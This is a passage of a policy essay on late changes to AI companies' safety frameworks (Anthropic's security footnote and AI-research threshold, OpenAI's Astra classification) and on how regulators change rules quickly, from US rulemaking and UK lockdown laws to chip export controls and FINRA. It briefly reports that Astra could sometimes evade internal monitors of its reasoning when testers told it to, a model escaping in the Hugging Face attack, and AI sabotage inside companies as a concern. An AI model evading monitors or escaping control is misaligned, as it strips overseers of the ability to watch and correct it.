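Anthropic made a much smaller change with much less notice. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, Claude Opus 4, it amended a footnote on security. The ASL-3 security standard defines which thieves Anthropic must be able to keep away from its model weights. The only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", where "state-compromised" means controlled by a government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision on its updates page.

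Anthropic explained the change in the policy's change log by referring to the two dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. The first was that a model might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The second danger was AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which generally does not require anyone to steal the weights.

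The argument about weapons has a gap, because an employee who stole the weights could post them online, giving any number of people an unguarded model that the company could not take back. Anthropic could reply that very few employees would both want to do this and be able to, which is probably true, but it was also true when the company wrote the stricter footnote.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change soon after the launch. He pointed out that the company's definition of a sophisticated insider covered employees with access to systems that process the weights, a group that could include much of the technical staff.

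The amendment affected the launch only if Anthropic could not already stop such insiders on May 13. In that case, the old footnote would have forced the company to delay Claude Opus 4 or break its policy. A dated security assessment from that month would show whether it could stop them. Anthropic published the change with a redline and an explanation, but outsiders who disagreed had eight days to notice the changed footnote before the launch.

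### The threshold for automated AI research

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that can do AI research. The company worries that such systems could speed up progress so much that safety work falls behind. Since March 2025, it has changed the threshold's wording in at least four versions of the policy, while its models have come steadily closer to reaching it.

| Date | Version | What would cross the threshold |
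|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | 2.1 | Two separate thresholds: fully automating entry-level AI research work, and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| February 24, 2026 | 3.0 | One threshold: fitting two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year |
| April 2, 2026 | 3.1 | The same, but the doubling has to be in the progress of AI capabilities and not in researchers' productivity |
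| July 8, 2026 | 3.4 | The doubling has to show in the overall pace, so gains from AI that only offset a slowdown elsewhere do not count |

The February change had the most awkward timing. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but added that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold.

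The change had less effect than it might have, though, because Anthropic had started doing much of what the old threshold required before dropping it. The threshold called for a written case about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. When Anthropic launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model from then on, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10.

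The April and July changes are more technical. If AI tools double what each researcher gets done, progress does not necessarily double, because it also depends on things like computing power. The earlier wording could be read to mean that doubled productivity was enough to meet the threshold, and version 3.1 ruled out that reading. Anthropic wrote on its updates page that neither of the changes it listed for version 3.1 significantly altered the policy's substance, but in the policy's own log it acknowledged making "some substantive changes" to this threshold to reflect what it had meant all along.

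The July version also covers the case where a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI tools brought it back to its old pace. In one sense the tools have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and here the trend would probably continue instead of accelerating. This makes sense if the worry is the overall speed of AI, but less sense for deciding how well to protect the weights, since a thief with plenty of chips would get the full benefit of the stolen model.

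Anthropic also changed the baseline it measures against. Older versions used the average pace from 2018 to 2024, which the company roughly estimated as a 35-fold yearly increase in effective training compute. This measure combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Fitting two years of progress at that pace into one year would mean an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. By version 3.4 the baseline was both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it had seen over at least three model generations without such help. In Anthropic's example, a ninefold yearly increase would have to become 81-fold. The new baseline may well be more sensible, but outsiders now have to rely on the company's estimate of it.

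Each change settled a doubt in a way that made the threshold harder to cross, which looks bad, but Anthropic seems to have announced the crossing anyway. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish technology site, relays a finding by CASRAI, a research administration organisation. According to CASRAI, Anthropic originally warned in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for sharply accelerated AI development, and by November 10 the wording was "has met". The article also cites a Financial Times report, from the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company had activated part of its policy. The account is second-hand, so anyone relying on it should check the filing.

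If it is right, Anthropic crossed its threshold despite the definition, and the more important change was to what crossing the threshold requires. It no longer commits the company to security strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights. Instead, the company must get an outside review of its Risk Report if it redacts the report significantly, and it makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do.

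A company's admission that it has crossed a threshold usually counts in its favour, because the admission is against its interests. That reason applies less to a stock market filing. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, accused Anthropic's leaders of privately telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage. If he is right, reaching the threshold was good news for at least some readers of the filing. But investors could sue if the filing was inaccurate.

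### Astra and OpenAI's rewrite

While OpenAI was deciding whether a model had crossed one of the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, it announced that it would rewrite the framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. For models at that level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

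On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite prompted by models that were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

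The circumstances gave reason for concern. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denied this and said its leads for each kind of risk all reported to its head of safety. Constantin (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in the July attack on Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

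OpenAI did not raise the threshold for Astra, though an outsider could reasonably have expected it to. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, on almost exactly the April 2025 wording. In expert tests, Astra had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system. To avoid the classification, OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, but it read its rule against its own interest.

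It is harder to judge whether OpenAI did what the rule required next. The 2025 framework set a High standard for safeguards but left the Critical standard to be written later. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In the September 1 post, OpenAI explained that safeguards for a model like Astra had to cover attackers misusing the model and the model acting without authorisation. In the same post, it concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

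OpenAI therefore never publicly took the position that Astra was Critical and lacked the required safeguards, so it never acknowledged a duty to halt. If the duty began on August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, its continued work on Astra complied only if the security measures it announced that day counted as the missing standard. If the duty began on September 1, there was nothing left to halt. The framework refers to a model that "reaches" the threshold, which favours OpenAI, but a company that waits for certainty can do a lot of development in the meantime.

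OpenAI both wrote the new standard and judged whether it was good enough. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors as one of its safeguards, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra respected security limits much more reliably than the earlier model, so its conclusion may well have been right. But no outsider could compare the safeguards with a standard that predated the model.

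The August announcement included no draft of the new framework and no date for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release. When a new framework appears, readers should compare it with the wording that OpenAI applied to Astra.

### Telling a correction from an evasion

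A late change is suspicious because a rule burdens its author most when it is about to apply. But that is also when people find out whether the wording works. In 2023 nobody needed to know whether "doubling the rate of progress" counted cases where AI had only offset a slowdown. Anthropic wrote that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and others who have tried to define it would probably agree.

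A change made just before a rule applies is weaker evidence of evasion than it looks if honest corrections also tend to come late. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of evasive changes and 60 percent of honest corrections come just before a rule applies. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of evasion only from 50 percent to 60 percent on learning that a change came late.

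But some flaws are visible earlier, which weakens the excuse. In April 2025, the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and found it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse would have to provide. OpenAI noted in the framework that the Critical standard did not exist yet. It had sixteen months to write one before Astra launched, and a standard written in 2025 would have been much more convincing than one written in the week of the launch.

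A company that changes a threshold can best show the effect by publishing its current model's scores under both the old and new versions, which takes little extra work if it has already run the tests. Anthropic did something close to this in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the short interval had led to rushed work. Readers could see the breach and the new rule together and judge whether the delay justified the longer interval.

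OpenAI judged Astra under its existing rules and left the rewrite for later models. A rule-maker that does this gives up most of what it could gain from the timing of a rule change. Anthropic's May 2025 amendment, by contrast, applied to the company's next launch.

The direction of the changes is also informative, though less than critics tend to assume. If drafting mistakes were random, some corrections would make a rule stricter, so a long run of changes that all loosen it suggests that something other than accuracy is driving them. But companies mostly notice the mistakes that get in their way, so even an honest company will correct more rules that are too strict than too lax, and its record can look the same as a dishonest company's.

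Internal records would help most, particularly dated ones that show whether staff raised the problem before or after the model's results came in. An attorney general can demand them, and a company can choose to share them. For its review of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR received an unpublished document with some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). If dated, results like those could show whether Anthropic began rewording its threshold before or after its research started to accelerate.

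## Hearing objections when rules change fast

Outsiders had no procedure for objecting when Anthropic changed its footnote on insiders in May 2025. A US agency that wants to change a regulation normally has to go through notice and comment first. This gives outsiders a proper hearing, but it is slow, and governments in a hurry often change the rules first and hear objections afterwards.

### What a comment period adds and what it costs

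The officials who write a rule seldom know how it will work in every hospital or chip factory, and inviting comments is a fairly easy way to find out. The duty to answer comments matters more than the invitation to submit them. An official who must respond in writing to a serious objection has to either change the rule or give a reason not to, and a court can later check that reason. The wait before a rule takes effect also gives people time to prepare.

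In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average to complete. Comment periods usually last only a month or two, so most of that time went to drafting, review within the government and answering comments.

An agency must follow the same procedure to amend a regulation as to make one, so a rule that took four years to write may take as long to correct. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that building a record that would survive a lawsuit had "ossified" rulemaking. Agencies wrote fewer rules, were reluctant to reopen old ones, and put more of their policy into guidance, which they can issue without public comment.

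In 1971, for example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted most of the limits on chemicals in American workplaces. In 1989 it tried to tighten or add several hundred at once, but three years later a federal appeals court struck down the whole package because the agency had not justified each limit separately. Most of the 1971 limits still apply. The main obstacle was what the statute required the agency to prove, rather than the need to hear comments.

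The evidence for ossification in general is weaker. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the idea on four decades of rules, mostly from the Interior Department, and found little sign that it was a serious or widespread problem. McGarity is probably right about large, contested rules but wrong about routine ones. Unfortunately, rules for a technology like AI are likely to be contested and to need frequent revision.

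### Acting first and taking comments later

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make rules, has an exception for "good cause". An agency may skip the proposal if notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), agencies may find it impracticable when they have to meet a deadline set by statute, unnecessary for technical corrections, and contrary to the public interest in an emergency. The fast route then works like this:

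1. The agency decides that it has good cause and explains why, briefly, in the rule itself.
2. It publishes the rule in the *Federal Register* without having proposed it. Good cause can also excuse the usual thirty-day wait, so the rule may apply that same day.
3. If it wants comments, it issues the text as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and sets a deadline for comments, often 30 or 60 days later.
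4. It then confirms, amends or withdraws the rule. No general deadline applies to this step, and the rule stays in force in the meantime.

Courts check whether an agency had good cause to skip public comment. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency used an interim final rule to help Navistar, a truck maker whose engines did not meet a pollution limit. The rule let Navistar keep selling the engines if it paid a penalty on each one. Competitors that had already paid to meet the limit sued. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA*, the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down because the only emergency was one Navistar had created for itself.

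The Supreme Court has been less strict about how agencies treat the comments they receive. In 2017 the government issued two interim final rules that let more employers leave contraception out of their staff's health insurance. It took comments and confirmed the rules a year later with few changes. Opponents argued that officials had never had an open mind. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Court held that the statute does not require an open mind. It was enough that the government had given notice, taken comments, published its reasons and allowed thirty days before the final rules applied.

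Agencies often skip the proposal stage. According to GAO, from 2003 to 2010 they did so for about 35 percent of the 568 major rules they published (those with a large economic effect, such as $100 million a year) and about 44 percent of some 30,000 smaller rules. In GAO's sample, agencies cited good cause for 77 percent of the major rules that had no proposal.

GAO examined 123 of those major rules more closely. For 84 of them, the issuing agency pointed to a statute that allowed it to skip the proposal, dictated the content of the rule or set a tight deadline, so Congress was responsible for much of the hurry. Agencies invited comments on 77 of the 123 rules after issuing them. For 26 of those 77, they neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up, and some of the 26 had an impact of a billion dollars a year or more.

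One of the 26 rules defined a "pre-existing condition" for the 2010 health reform law and drew 4,627 comments. Officials explained that about 4,100 of them concerned a single aspect of the rule and that the comments had informed later guidance, according to The Hill's *Study*. But an agency can answer most of 4,100 comments on the same subject in a few paragraphs.

GAO also found that agencies often improved their rules when they responded to comments. It recommended that the White House's Office of Management and Budget encourage them to answer comments on major rules that had skipped the proposal stage. *GAO Calls on Agencies to Respond to All Comments*, in The Regulatory Review, reported that the office preferred a "case-specific approach". GAO still lists the recommendation as open. GAO's figures are old, but agencies are still free to leave such comments unanswered. By the time the comments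 arrive, many objectors have already paid to comply, and the agency has less reason to change the rule.

Agencies can also use good cause to speed up repeals. In April 2025 President Trump told them to use it, where the law allowed, to remove regulations that were unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. The rationale is that repealing an unlawful rule requires no public comment, but commenters would often dispute whether the rule is unlawful.

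### England's lockdown rules

England had a much better case for haste in March 2020, when coronavirus infections were doubling every few days and a sixty-day comment period would have been unreasonable. The official pandemic inquiry reported in 2025 that, according to modelling, locking down a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave.

Ministers imposed the restrictions through statutory instruments, which are regulations a minister makes under powers in an Act of Parliament. UK Parliament's *Made affirmative* describes a procedure they could use for urgent ones. The minister signs the instrument into law, usually with immediate effect, and it lapses unless Parliament approves it within a set period. For the lockdown regulations, this was 28 days, not counting recesses.

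On March 23, 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told people to stay at home. The regulations that gave this legal force took effect at 1 p.m. on March 26, an hour and a half before the government presented them to Parliament, which had just gone into recess. The House of Commons did not debate them until May 4. Ministers had already amended them by then, and amended them three more times before replacing them on July 4.

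By April 2021, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had counted at least 65 changes to the coronavirus regulations. The Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard*, which covers the whole UK Parliament and not only rules for England, lists 582 coronavirus instruments of all kinds that the government laid up to March 2022. They made up 30 percent of all instruments in that time and came at an average of six a week. In the first year, Parliament never debated roughly 330 of the 415 coronavirus regulations.

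Even counting them was hard. The government put the total at 127 on July 20, 2020, in an answer printed in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Leader of the House* (2020). Four days later Lord Purvis, a Liberal Democrat peer, put it at 154, probably because he defined the category more broadly.

In *Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (No. 2) (England) Regulations 2020 Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2020), Purvis told the House of Lords that three-quarters of the instruments had broken the convention of giving Parliament 21 days to examine a measure before it applies. Twelve had come into force before ministers laid them, including one that week. He rejected the government's excuse, arguing that Parliament could have found time to debate coronavirus measures earlier because they made up less than a third of all instruments since January.

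The government answered that the procedure had let it put the necessary legislation in place swiftly. This is convincing for March but not for September, when ministers limited most gatherings to six people. They announced the "rule of six" five days ahead but published the regulations less than half an hour before they took effect on September 14, so pub owners could not read them until nearly midnight. The Commons voted on them on October 6. An emergency explains why Parliament could not vote first, but not why the regulations were published so late.

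By the end of that month, ministers had used powers in 100 different Acts to make their coronavirus instruments, according to the Hansard Society's *Building on the 'Brady amendment'* (2020). Graham Brady, a senior Conservative MP, had drafted an amendment that would have required votes on coronavirus measures in advance. The Speaker did not allow a vote on it, but the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised that the Commons would vote beforehand, where possible, on significant measures covering all of England. MPs approved the second lockdown by 516 to 38 on November 4, the day before it began.

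Advance votes were therefore possible once the government had agreed to hold them. But they gave objections only a limited hearing, because Parliament can accept or reject an instrument but almost never amend it. An MP who supported the lockdown but thought one of its exceptions made no sense could not vote against that exception alone.

The public and the police also had trouble telling the law from advice. In spring 2020 ministers told people in England to limit exercise to once a day, but the regulations set no such limit. In January 2021, police in Derbyshire fined two women £200 each for driving about five miles to walk by a reservoir. Staying local was in the government guidance but not in the regulations, and the police withdrew the fines and apologised. Guidance and regulations changed at about the same time, often announced in the same press conference, so people had to find the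 legal text to know which was which.

Going to court did not help much either. The businessman Simon Dolan challenged the first lockdown in spring 2020, but ministers had replaced the regulations by the time a judge considered the case in July. In December the Court of Appeal agreed that the challenge had become largely academic, but it still ruled on the main question and held that ministers had the power to impose a lockdown.

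### Export controls on AI chips

English ministers eventually had to go to Parliament, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, can change its rules on AI chips without hearing from anybody. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, published in the U.S. Code as *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts most of the bureau's work from the notice-and-comment requirement and from the provisions under which people normally sue agencies. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that it could still step in if the bureau plainly exceeded its powers. That test is very hard to meet, and the Chinese textile company that brought the case failed it.

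The exemption has a good reason. If the bureau proposed a ban on selling some chip to China and waited sixty days for comments, Chinese buyers would stock up in the meantime. This reason does not apply when the bureau loosens controls.

In January 2025, during the last full week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the AI Diffusion rule, an interim final rule that set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. The rule divided countries into three tiers, from close allies to countries such as China, for which the bureau would normally refuse a licence. It appeared in the *Federal Register* on January 15 with an effective date of January 13.

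The bureau invited comments, but it set the deadline for May 15, the day companies had to start complying with most of the rule (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). A company that used the full comment period could not have had an answer before it had to comply.

On May 13, two days before both deadlines, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The bureau had received 67 comments when the comment period closed.

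The Commerce Department tried to withdraw its Diffusion rule by press release, causing confusion that lasted eighteen months. In the web version of the release, the department had "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to look into it. In a May 2026 legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO concluded that the Diffusion rule was still legally in force. It also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Once a rule is submitted, Congress can use a special fast procedure to vote it down.

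The department had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion. GAO answered that an agency may decide which violations to pursue first without making a new rule, but that deciding to pursue none removes the obligation itself. The distinction is sensible, but GAO made it a year after the press release.

The Diffusion rule had moved a licence requirement dating from November 2023 to a different section of the regulations. When the bureau stopped enforcing the Diffusion rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. The bureau told them that it did, as Holland & Knight (2026) explained to clients that June. Chips bound for companies headquartered in China still needed a licence, wherever those companies operated.

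The bureau changed its other chip controls several times during this period. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and three months later the administration assured Nvidia that sales could resume, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In September the bureau issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, then suspended it within two months because of trade talks with China. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the rule was due to return on November 10, 2026, unless the bureau acted again.

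| Date | Change | Did the bureau invite comments? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion rule sets up worldwide licensing | Yes, once the rule was in effect |
| April 2025 | Sales of H20 chips to China stop | No |
| May 2025 | The department stops enforcing the Diffusion rule | No |
| July 2025 | Sales of H20 chips to China may resume | No |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule extends the blacklists | Yes, once the rule was in effect |
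| November 2025 | The bureau suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | No |
| January 2026 | H200 chips for China move from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review | No |
| November 2026 | Data centres need a licence to sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Yes, once the rule was in effect |

The bureau invited comments on three changes, all of which made the controls stricter. It invited none when it loosened them, even though people who worry about China's military use of AI would have had the most to say then and inviting comments would not have set off stockpiling.

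The January 2026 change shows how few people can object. President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its second-best chip, the H200, to China if the government received 25 percent. The government collects the money as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for compulsory testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the sales possible. It took effect on the day it was published and cited the statutory exemption from public comment.

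The export control statute prohibits charging a fee "in connection with" a licence application, so the arrangement may be illegal. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out good arguments on both sides, but also reasons to doubt that anyone could bring the case. The chipmakers are the obvious plaintiffs, but if they won, the government might refuse the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware, but only for access to its records. Congress could still intervene, and under one bill certain chip licences for China would need its approval by joint resolution.

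The latest change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect when it was published on November 19. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion rule but keeps a few parts of it, including one licence exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

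Comments are open until January 19, 2027. Data centres that already serve such customers on a large scale must get a licence within 90 days, by about February 17, or face restrictions on future supplies. That leaves the bureau four weeks to answer objections before the operators need their licences, but it has not promised to do so. The rule gives qualifying shipments already on the way 30 days to arrive. Sofrimport, the importer with apples at sea, had to go to court for that kind of protection.

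It is also unclear who will consider the comments. People must send them to the Bureau of Industry and Security, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. An official at the bureau may agree that the computing threshold is set at the wrong level and still be unable to change it.

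### How the brokers' regulator changes its rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can act quickly without being the only judge of objections to its own rules. FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

When FINRA wants to change a rule, it files the new text with the SEC, marks what it is adding and deleting, and explains the purpose and the likely effect on competition. It must also post the filing on its website within two business days. The SEC publishes a notice, usually takes comments for 21 days, and has 45 days from the notice to approve the change, reject it or open a longer review. If every extension is used, the process can take 240 days. If the SEC misses the final deadline, the change counts as approved.

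Some changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them with the SEC. They include interpretations of existing rules, new fees for members, and changes that do not significantly affect investors or burden competition. FINRA normally has to wait 30 days before applying that last group. Outsiders can still comment on all of these changes. For 60 days after the filing, the SEC can suspend a change and open a review, then approve or reject it.

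An interim final rule also takes effect before anyone can object, but the agency that wrote it considers the objections, whenever it chooses, if at all. Objections to FINRA's rules go to a separate body, the SEC, which has a fixed period in which to act. But the SEC may just take the regulator's word, as it did with the Options Clearing Corporation, another self-regulating body, which wanted to raise capital from the exchanges that owned it and pay them dividends. Trading firms objected, and in 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the SEC's approval back because the agency had relied on the corporation's analysis instead of checking it.

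### The proposal for an AI version

Several proposals for a similar AI body appeared in 2026. A Lawfare contributor suggested one in April, and Google included one in a policy framework in June. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that this version would put the body under the SEC.

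Hassabis wants the AI companies to fund the body and wants independent technical experts on its board. It would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He hoped to have it running by the end of the year. But it was unclear which tests the administration had in mind or who would pay for them, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing a body to test models before release, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). The idea was still a proposal, with no statute behind it.

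FINRA's power depends on such a statute. Brokers who deal with the public have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The AI industry already has a voluntary group, the Frontier Model Forum, which has no statutory authority or government supervisor. Every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it when Lawfare described it. If companies could leave a new body as easily, it might lose members by adopting a stricter rule.

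Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that she thinks outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other measures, such as a duty for companies to fix the problems the testers find.

The SEC knows a great deal about brokers but has little experience of AI, so it would probably find it harder to tell a sound change in a biological weapons test from a convenient one. Secrecy would make this worse, because an AI body could not publish all its test questions. FINRA can publish a marked copy of every rule, since brokers' rules are not dangerous to read. FINRA also regulates thousands of firms, while a handful of companies would dominate an AI body and could write standards that newcomers could not afford to meet.

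Others doubt the FINRA model itself. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) notes that critics have called bodies like FINRA an "administrative state inside the administrative state", but argues that AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking and that such a body may be the best option. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, raises constitutional objections. Courts have become more sympathetic to such objections. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC reviewed the decision. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the SEC's power to review rules and control the important decisions as the system's public backstop. An AI body without similar oversight would be in a weaker legal position, and outsiders could complain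 only to the body itself.

FINRA's procedure for immediate changes would suit company safety frameworks better than a comment period. If it had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could still have amended its footnote and launched Claude Opus 4 on schedule. But the company would have had to file its reasons with a supervisor, and Ryan Greenblatt could have sent his criticism to someone with the power to suspend the change.

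## Challenging guidance and soft law

An agency can issue guidance without filing it with a supervisor, whereas FINRA must file its rules, and usually without inviting comments first. The justification is that a firm that disagrees with guidance is free to do something else and argue its case if the agency objects. In practice, firms often follow guidance closely, and when an agency changes it, courts may refuse to hear those who object because the change has not yet had a legal effect on them.

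### Why firms follow guidance

Suppose FDA guidance recommends a certain kind of trial for a class of drugs. A company could run a cheaper trial and argue that it proves just as much. But it cannot sell the drug without the FDA's approval, and it may lose years if the reviewers disagree. It will almost certainly run the recommended trial, even if the officials who wrote the guidance meant it only as advice.

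*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), by the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, reports what 135 people told him about this kind of pressure. He interviewed them between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each, for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. About half worked in industry, a quarter in agencies and a fifth for nonprofits and unions. Of the 100 who worked outside the agencies, 58 were former agency officials. Parrillo started with people the Conference knew and found the rest through successive referrals.

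This sample cannot show how often firms feel pressure, because it leans towards people who have spent their careers dealing with agencies, and nearly half of them were experts on either the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the FDA. But it is useful for learning how the pressure works. Court cases show much less about that, because few guidance documents reach a court.

In *Shining Light on the Federal Regulatory Process*, testimony to a House committee, Parrillo (2018) traced the pressure to follow guidance to four causes. Some firms need the agency's approval before they can act, as the drug company does. Others face constant inspection under complicated rules and will break one sooner or later, so they follow guidance to earn the agency's trust. Many firms now employ compliance officers, whose training and careers favour good relations with regulators. Finally, a firm that might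 face penalties considers how likely the agency is to catch it, how much its defence would cost, and how badly the case could end. In some fields, it cannot get an independent hearing without taking a risk that few firms would accept.

Firms pay less attention to guidance where these causes are weak. Parrillo's examples include the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work and workplace safety rules for most employers.

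Critics of guidance often accuse officials of bad faith. An influential 1992 article by the law professor Robert Anthony argued that agencies often meant to coerce firms while pretending otherwise. Parrillo thinks this is normally wrong. The officials who write guidance did not create the permit system that makes firms follow it, and they cannot abolish that system, so telling them not to coerce anyone achieves very little.

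### Why agencies refuse exceptions

Officials can relieve the pressure to follow guidance by considering exceptions when firms ask for them. This openness justifies letting agencies issue guidance without a comment period, since firms that had no say in the guidance should at least get a fair hearing when an agency applies it.

Parrillo found several reasons why agencies are unintentionally inflexible. If an agency makes an exception for one firm, its competitors complain, and some ask for the same treatment. Journalists and members of Congress suspect favouritism. Each request takes time to study, and many agencies want a senior official to approve every exception, although these officials have the least time and know the least about the details. Firms hesitate to go over the head of an inspector they will meet again next year. The difference between guidance and a rule is not obvious to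 people who aren't lawyers, and many staff do not fully grasp it. A former EPA official who had found the agency's staff rigid said "they feel stuck" and did not blame them.

He prefers a remedy he calls principled flexibility, in which the agency gives a written reason for each exception and makes the exception available to everyone in the same position. This resembles the duty of British and European authorities to follow their own policies or explain why not. It would also help people outside the industry, who could see from the published reasons whether the agency was quietly abandoning its guidance. But writing reasons takes staff time, which agencies with many cases and small budgets do not have.

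He was less forgiving of officials who refuse exceptions because they are sure the guidance is right. An agency that is that certain should issue a legislative rule through notice and comment.

### The cost of adding procedure

Agencies could be required to take comments on guidance, as they do on regulations, but Parrillo warned Congress that heavy procedure could lead them to state no policy at all. They would instead decide case by case, and firms might learn what an agency wanted only when it refused an application or imposed a penalty. A drug company executive told Parrillo that he could see the argument for proper regulations in the abstract, but preferred to know what the FDA was thinking "rather than wait twenty years".

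Agencies that don't issue general guidance also end up giving private advice. A former official of the Securities and Exchange Commission recalled spending 30 hours a week answering firms' questions by telephone. The answers varied from caller to caller, and firms that didn't call received no advice.

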